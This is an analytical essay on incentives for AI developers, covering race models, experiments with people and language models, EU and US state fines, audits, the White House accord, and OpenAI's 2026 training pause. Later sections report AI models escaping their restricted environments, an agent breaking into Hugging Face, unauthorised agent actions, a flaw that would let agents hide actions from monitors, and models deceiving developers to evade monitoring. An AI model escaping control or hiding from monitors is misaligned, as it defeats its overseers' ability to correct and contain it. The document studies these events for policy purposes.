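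Faster safety research helps less if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually past the threshold, because it then also keeps racing developers closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium in this case even if safety advances almost as fast as the developers can.

A flat tax on profits would not move the cutoffs, because it reduces the payoffs from racing and pacing by the same proportion. To change the choice, a tax would have to reduce how fast profits grow with capability.

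Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose that a new model becomes public, and starts to bring in profits and create risk, only after a delay of L. A developer that secretly starts racing can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead if both race afterwards. With the example's values and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can last:

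| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 2.2 |
| 0.03 | 4.8 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 |
| 0.05 or more | No limit |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside organisations such as METR that follow a company's internal research, could shorten the delay. A shorter delay would make pacing possible in more cases, but the developers could still race, because mutual racing is an equilibrium outcome at every delay in this version of the model. The model also assumes that internal systems are harmless until the company deploys them. If they can cause a disaster earlier, a company that keeps its lead secret also hides that danger.

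Developers in this model can resume racing at any time, so a developer that slows down first risks little if its rival does not follow. An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), instead assumes that stopping is irreversible and that each developer learns its rival has stopped only after a delay. In that model too, there can be an equilibrium in which both developers race forever.

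Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about one developer acting alone. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power for research on more capable AI. In the main example, if they race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, that period lasts 69 months and the probability is about 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less. This may be partly because their shares are fixed, so they cannot threaten to speed up later. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate the mechanism and do not predict real risks.

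Gan also considers developers that publish all their findings on AI capabilities immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and each bears all the risk that its research adds, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. This requires much more openness than an evaluator's report on a company's progress, because rivals must be able to use the findings. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

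### People in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when speed brings both profit and risk. They paired online participants, who each played the role of a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5. The choices also earned experimental currency, of which 100 units were worth £2:

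| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, and tied players shared them. Only players who won or tied could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

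Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypothesis that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels in the regression sample, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

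The incentive to avoid Unsafe had become much stronger. From the paper's formulas, players who made the same choice throughout the race could expect the following payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player who can only choose between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe does best by matching its rival. Both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are therefore equilibria, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cuts the payoff from mutual Unsafe play by three quarters, but against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a player still earns slightly less by always playing Safe than by always playing Unsafe.

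The result suggests that a designer shouldn't rely on larger penalties alone, particularly when penalties are already severe and developers expect their rivals to be Unsafe. Larger penalties could still have an effect. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the true difference could be up to about 6 percentage points in either direction, or more if the two players in a pair influence each other.

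Participants chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, at a maximum risk of 10%. (A figure caption in the preprint gives the opposite direction, but the summary table and regressions both support this one.) This comparison is weaker because the researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the first results. Also, 69% of participants in the 10% condition were from South Africa, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in the regressions, which adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

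### Reacting to the rival and to falling behind

The paper's title refers to a different finding, that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. This finding is exploratory because the researchers had not registered it as a hypothesis. In the full regressions, the coefficient was 0.61 to 0.64 for a player who chose Safe in the previous round and is in an average race position. If such a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, an Unsafe move by the opponent raises this to about 65%.

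Some of this association may reflect differences between pairs. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more Unsafe than others throughout the race, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the chance of choosing Unsafe, for example from 50% to 57%. This effect was barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. In a simpler regression that treated all situations alike, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, possibly because players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead.

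The game's rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can earn an extra 1.4 units per round from Unsafe without risking anything. A fine of more than 1.4 for every Unsafe round, whether or not the player wins, would remove that reason. The experiment did not test such a fine.

The experiment is weak evidence of how large companies would respond to penalties. Its participants were individuals playing for a few pounds over about ten rounds, whereas a company has more at stake, takes advice and can negotiate with its rivals. The setback harmed only the player who caused it, so the experiment included neither harm to the public nor the shared disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison with people who developed the technology alone.

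### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models accessed through their providers. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

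The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. It also shows what Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts for imitators who respond strongly to payoffs.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
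| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to every increase in risk, while the two GPT models barely responded or showed no consistent pattern. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. A designer who tested a larger penalty on only one of these models could therefore conclude that it works perfectly or that it does nothing, depending on the model.

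Even GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was closest to the human average, did not reproduce the range of human behaviour. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, human sequences appeared in all eleven groups, but more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them.

A model may also choose a plausible move without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested for this in a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the payoff for a single round. But it reconstructed the current state of the race only 37% of the time, worked out the next state 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff 17% of the time. The test doesn't show how often the seven other models made such mistakes.

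The smaller model's choices also depended on details that should not matter. The researchers presented the same game through different stories and labeled the choices P and Q. Some stories changed the share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points compared with a neutral description when P stood for Safe, but the stories made no difference when Q stood for Safe.

Pham and colleagues therefore call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. The table's figures for each model and risk level come from only ten races. The researchers also warn that Safe and Unsafe are moves in a game, so a model that often chooses Safe is not necessarily safe to deploy.

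### What leaders and followers do

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, followers race to catch up and leaders slow down when safety is close enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between states, has a similar case where a leader that fears catastrophe and is likely to win pauses while its rival races. The human experiment seems to match this pattern, at least after both players have chosen Safe, but the reasons differ. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's capability determines the risk to both developers, so a follower can race without adding to it. In the experiment, each player's risk comes from their own choices, and a leader has more reason to be careful because only players who win or tie can suffer a setback.

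The pattern differed between language models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that the models that had chosen Unsafe most often were more likely to be leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless the prompt described the executive's attitude to risk.

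The theory and the experiment also differ in how much a player gains by abandoning restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer gains no lead over a rival that responds immediately, and there is no final prize. In the experiment, players choose simultaneously, so a rival can respond only in the next round. A single Unsafe move can therefore be enough to win the whole prize, as in the evolutionary race model. This makes copying the rival's last move a weak deterrent, even though people did tend to respond to Unsafe with Unsafe.

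A designer could weaken this temptation by making victory less valuable. In Gan's main example, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, even if each developer still ignores the risk it imposes on the others. This falls to 69% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Both figures depend on removing the contest before making developers consider the risk to their rivals. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the main example and 44% in the lower-risk one.

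## Incentives that have been applied to AI developers

Real developers now face some of the incentives in these models. The European Union can fine them, three US states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Much of this dates from 2026, and one important requirement starts only in 2028, so there is far more evidence about how the schemes are meant to work than about their effects.

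### Fines in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires all providers to document certain information and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control.

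The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million therefore matters only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules
- fails to comply with a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
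- fails to take a measure that the Commission has requested
- denies the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could earn an extra €500 million by releasing a model early without the required risk assessment. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so by Becker's condition it deters the developer only if the developer expects at least a one-in-three chance of paying it. But the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. If the developer expected a fine of only €150 million, even certain detection would not deter it.

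The cap also lags behind the turnover of a fast-growing company. If turnover triples from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the largest possible fine is €300 million, or 1% of current turnover. A company that earns most of its money outside AI faces a much higher cap than an AI specialist with an equally dangerous model.

Three of the four grounds punish developers for not cooperating, which should help the Commission find out what they are doing. However, the same maximum fine applies to all four, so a provider whose documents would reveal an infringement serious enough to incur it has little to lose by withholding them, unless the Commission fines each offence separately.

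The Commission can also remove a model from the market, which could deter developers more than a fine. A developer that makes 20% of its sales in the EU would lose more revenue in three months off the market than the largest fine would cost it.

### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The AI Office sent one set to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks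 with the office.

The second set gives researchers a rare chance to measure whether enforcement works. The rules had applied since 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. If many of these companies publish summaries soon after receiving a request, the threat of a fine is a plausible reason. Researchers would still need to estimate how many would have published anyway, for example from how quickly other companies published theirs before then.

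Enforcement was still at the information-gathering stage in late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including their number and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. In an open letter, several civil-society groups urged the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for more capacity to check those claims.

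This does not yet show that the fines are an empty threat. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. An effective penalty may also go unused because nobody breaks the rule. But developers have to believe the penalty could be imposed, and the Commission has reasons to be cautious. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, recounts that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

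Developers had already responded to the Act by deciding whether to sign its voluntary code of practice, which gives them a way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. All of these companies faced the same fines, so the fines alone cannot explain why their decisions differed.

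### State fines and independent audits

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must publish a framework, issue transparency reports, report serious safety incidents and register with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (Senate Bill 315) defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

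Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This structure mirrors New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table shows how long companies of different sizes would take to earn $3 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for one later violation, compared with an EU fine of 3% of annual revenue. It assumes that each company's revenue is unchanged from the previous year.

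| Annual revenue | Illinois: $3 million | EU: 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2.2 days | 11 days |
| $5 billion | 5.3 hours | 11 days |
| $50 billion | 32 minutes | 11 days |

A developer that gained $500 million from breaking the law would still profit unless the state penalised it for more than 160 separate violations. State penalties of this size are unlikely to deter a large developer alone. The Illinois law may influence developers more through the information it makes public.

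From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins find no equivalent requirement in California or New York. But PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires a single audit once a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply.

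The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version of the bill that passed the state Senate, sets out how these audits would work. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

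The payment rule prevents a developer from offering extra money for a favourable report. It also rules out paying auditors a bounty for each violation, an incentive that stopped working in Bova and colleagues' model once developers behaved well. But under a flat fee, a careless auditor earns as much as a thorough one, and the developer chooses the auditor. The vigilant incentive in Bova and colleagues' model would withhold payment from an auditor that missed a violation, but somebody would have to check the auditor's work.

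Another weakness is that the auditor judges the developer against a framework the developer wrote. The Senate version lists the subjects a framework has to cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer define the thresholds. A stricter framework gives an auditor more to object to, so audits could encourage developers to promise less. The bill partly counters this by requiring a developer to justify any major change to its framework and publish the change within 30 days. Outsiders could then see that the developer had weakened its promises, but the law would not necessarily prevent the developer from doing so.

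Developers also have to report only a narrow range of incidents. In the Senate version, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only in special cases, such as when the model had deceived the developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, or when the damage exceeded $1 billion. Regulators could therefore remain unaware of many near misses that would show them where safeguards are weak.

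Employees can notice problems that an annual audit would miss, but they may lose their jobs if they report them. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California's law lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. This makes reporting less risky for employees without requiring the state to detect problems itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. PYMNTS reports that the industry coalition TechNet and others criticised the audits during the debate. The companies' support does not show that the law changed their behaviour, because the audits were more than a year away. They may have expected to pass an audit easily, or preferred this law to a stricter one. They may also have been willing to accept the burden of audits as long as their rivals had to do the same, as in the models of an AI race where each developer prefers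 to be Safe only if the others are too.

### Promises to the White House

Voluntary commitments carry no fine of their own, so a company that breaks one risks mainly its reputation and perhaps stricter laws later. In 2023, 15 leading US companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden administration. According to the White House (2024), Apple joined them in July 2024, after Biden had issued an executive order that built on the commitments. Companies therefore had reason to think that such commitments could become the basis for government policy, and that signing was a way to influence it.

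The Trump administration has also relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026, Trump ordered a system in which developers can choose to let the government examine frontier models before their release. Fortune (2026) reports that he had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. The government was itself competing with China, which limited the burdens it was willing to place on developers.

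On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor would assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board would receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

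The observers in this scheme report mainly to the company they observe. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord's four main commitments also don't cover how companies choose and pay their auditors, or whether the auditors' findings are published. A company could hire a lenient auditor without breaking its promise, and customers and rivals would struggle to tell it from a company with a strict one.

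The accord also doesn't make one company's restraint depend on another's. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, in which the companies commit themselves to the controls whether or not the law requires them. The text also suggests that turning these steps into law may make sense. But the commitments don't ask any company to slow down or specify a response if a signatory breaks its word. The accord therefore differs from the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where developers hold back because a rival would respond to a breach by racing.

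The companies later agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from 4 December carried by The Jerusalem Post, says they must form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to check which companies have kept the promise, but a company could hire an auditor on time without having its models under control.

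Meta signed this accord but not the EU's code of practice. It may prefer promises without legal consequences, but it may also have objected to particular requirements in the code or wanted to stay on good terms with the US government. One company's choice between two very different documents cannot show which of these reasons mattered most. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page, so companies probably had much less to object to in it.

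### A pause at OpenAI

The clearest example of a developer slowing down is OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of the company's research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI strengthened its defences, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

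OpenAI's own account suggests that it paused training because of the incident. The repairs fit that account, since they addressed the kind of failure that had occurred and OpenAI resumed training once it had tested them. A company also has a private interest in preventing its models from escaping, because they could damage its systems or make it liable for harm to others. OpenAI might therefore have paused even without any outside incentive.

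However, OpenAI was already under pressure. In July, an AI agent powered by two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission gained its power to impose fines in August and asked leading developers about security later that month. The September incident could have made a fine more likely if OpenAI had carried on as before. It also threatened the company's reputation, as OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity and informing organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. It has now informed more than 100 organisations.

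There is less reason to think that OpenAI was responding to restraint by its rivals. If it had paused on condition that they did too, it should have resumed when they broke the agreement or when all of them were ready. Instead, OpenAI tied resuming to its own security work. Rivals could still have influenced the decision, because a company may find it easier to pause if it believes its competitors are also having problems.

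Outsiders also had trouble following what OpenAI was doing. The company said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. Rivals with no other source would have learned of the restart three weeks late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

External evaluators can provide some of the missing information. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that works on AI safety, published the results of a pilot review they had done at OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in its internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified this. Outsiders with access can therefore find important problems, but this review can't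 establish whether their presence makes a developer more careful, because nobody observed how OpenAI would have behaved without them.

### Finding out which incentive worked

An incident makes a developer more aware of the danger, but it also attracts regulators, alarms customers and gives rivals a reason to reconsider their plans. If the developer pauses soon afterwards, any of these could be the cause. Asking the developer may not settle the question, because it has reasons to present the pause as a responsible choice rather than a reaction to legal or commercial pressure.

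Problems that stay private would provide better evidence of why developers pause. If a developer also pauses when its own staff find a serious flaw that outsiders don't know about, fear of bad publicity is unlikely to be the main reason. Researchers would need access to internal records, including records of flaws that did not lead to a pause. Counting only announced pauses would make developers look more cautious than they are and exaggerate the role of publicity.

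Timing could help separate the influence of rivals from that of the law. A developer that follows its rivals should slow down soon after they do and speed up again when they resume, even if it has had no incident of its own. One that responds to the law should change its behaviour as a deadline approaches, or when it grows large enough for the law to apply. Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below the Illinois threshold of $500 million, but few companies train frontier models, and those near the threshold may differ greatly from the largest ones.

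The small number of cases limits statistical analysis. Suppose a law raised the chance of a pause after a serious incident from 40% to 50%. A researcher would need about 385 incidents under the law and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only a handful of incidents, only a very large effect would be detectable, and even that would be hard to attribute to any one cause if several laws and public scandals occurred in the same year.

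Incentives that affect some developers more than others at the same time would be easier to study. An insurer could charge developers less for liability cover if they pass an external audit. A government could require the same audit for some of its contracts, which would matter most to developers that sell to the public sector. In both cases, researchers could compare developers that had a lot of money at stake with those that had little. They would have to allow for the possibility that more careful developers had sought out the cheaper insurance or the government contracts.

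Safety ratings affect developers only if customers or investors act on them. A researcher could check whether sales change after a rating falls, and then whether the developer changes its safety practices. A higher score alone would not show that safety had improved, because a developer could concentrate on whatever the rating measures, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Tests that were not part of the rating, and that the developer did not know about in advance, would provide better evidence.
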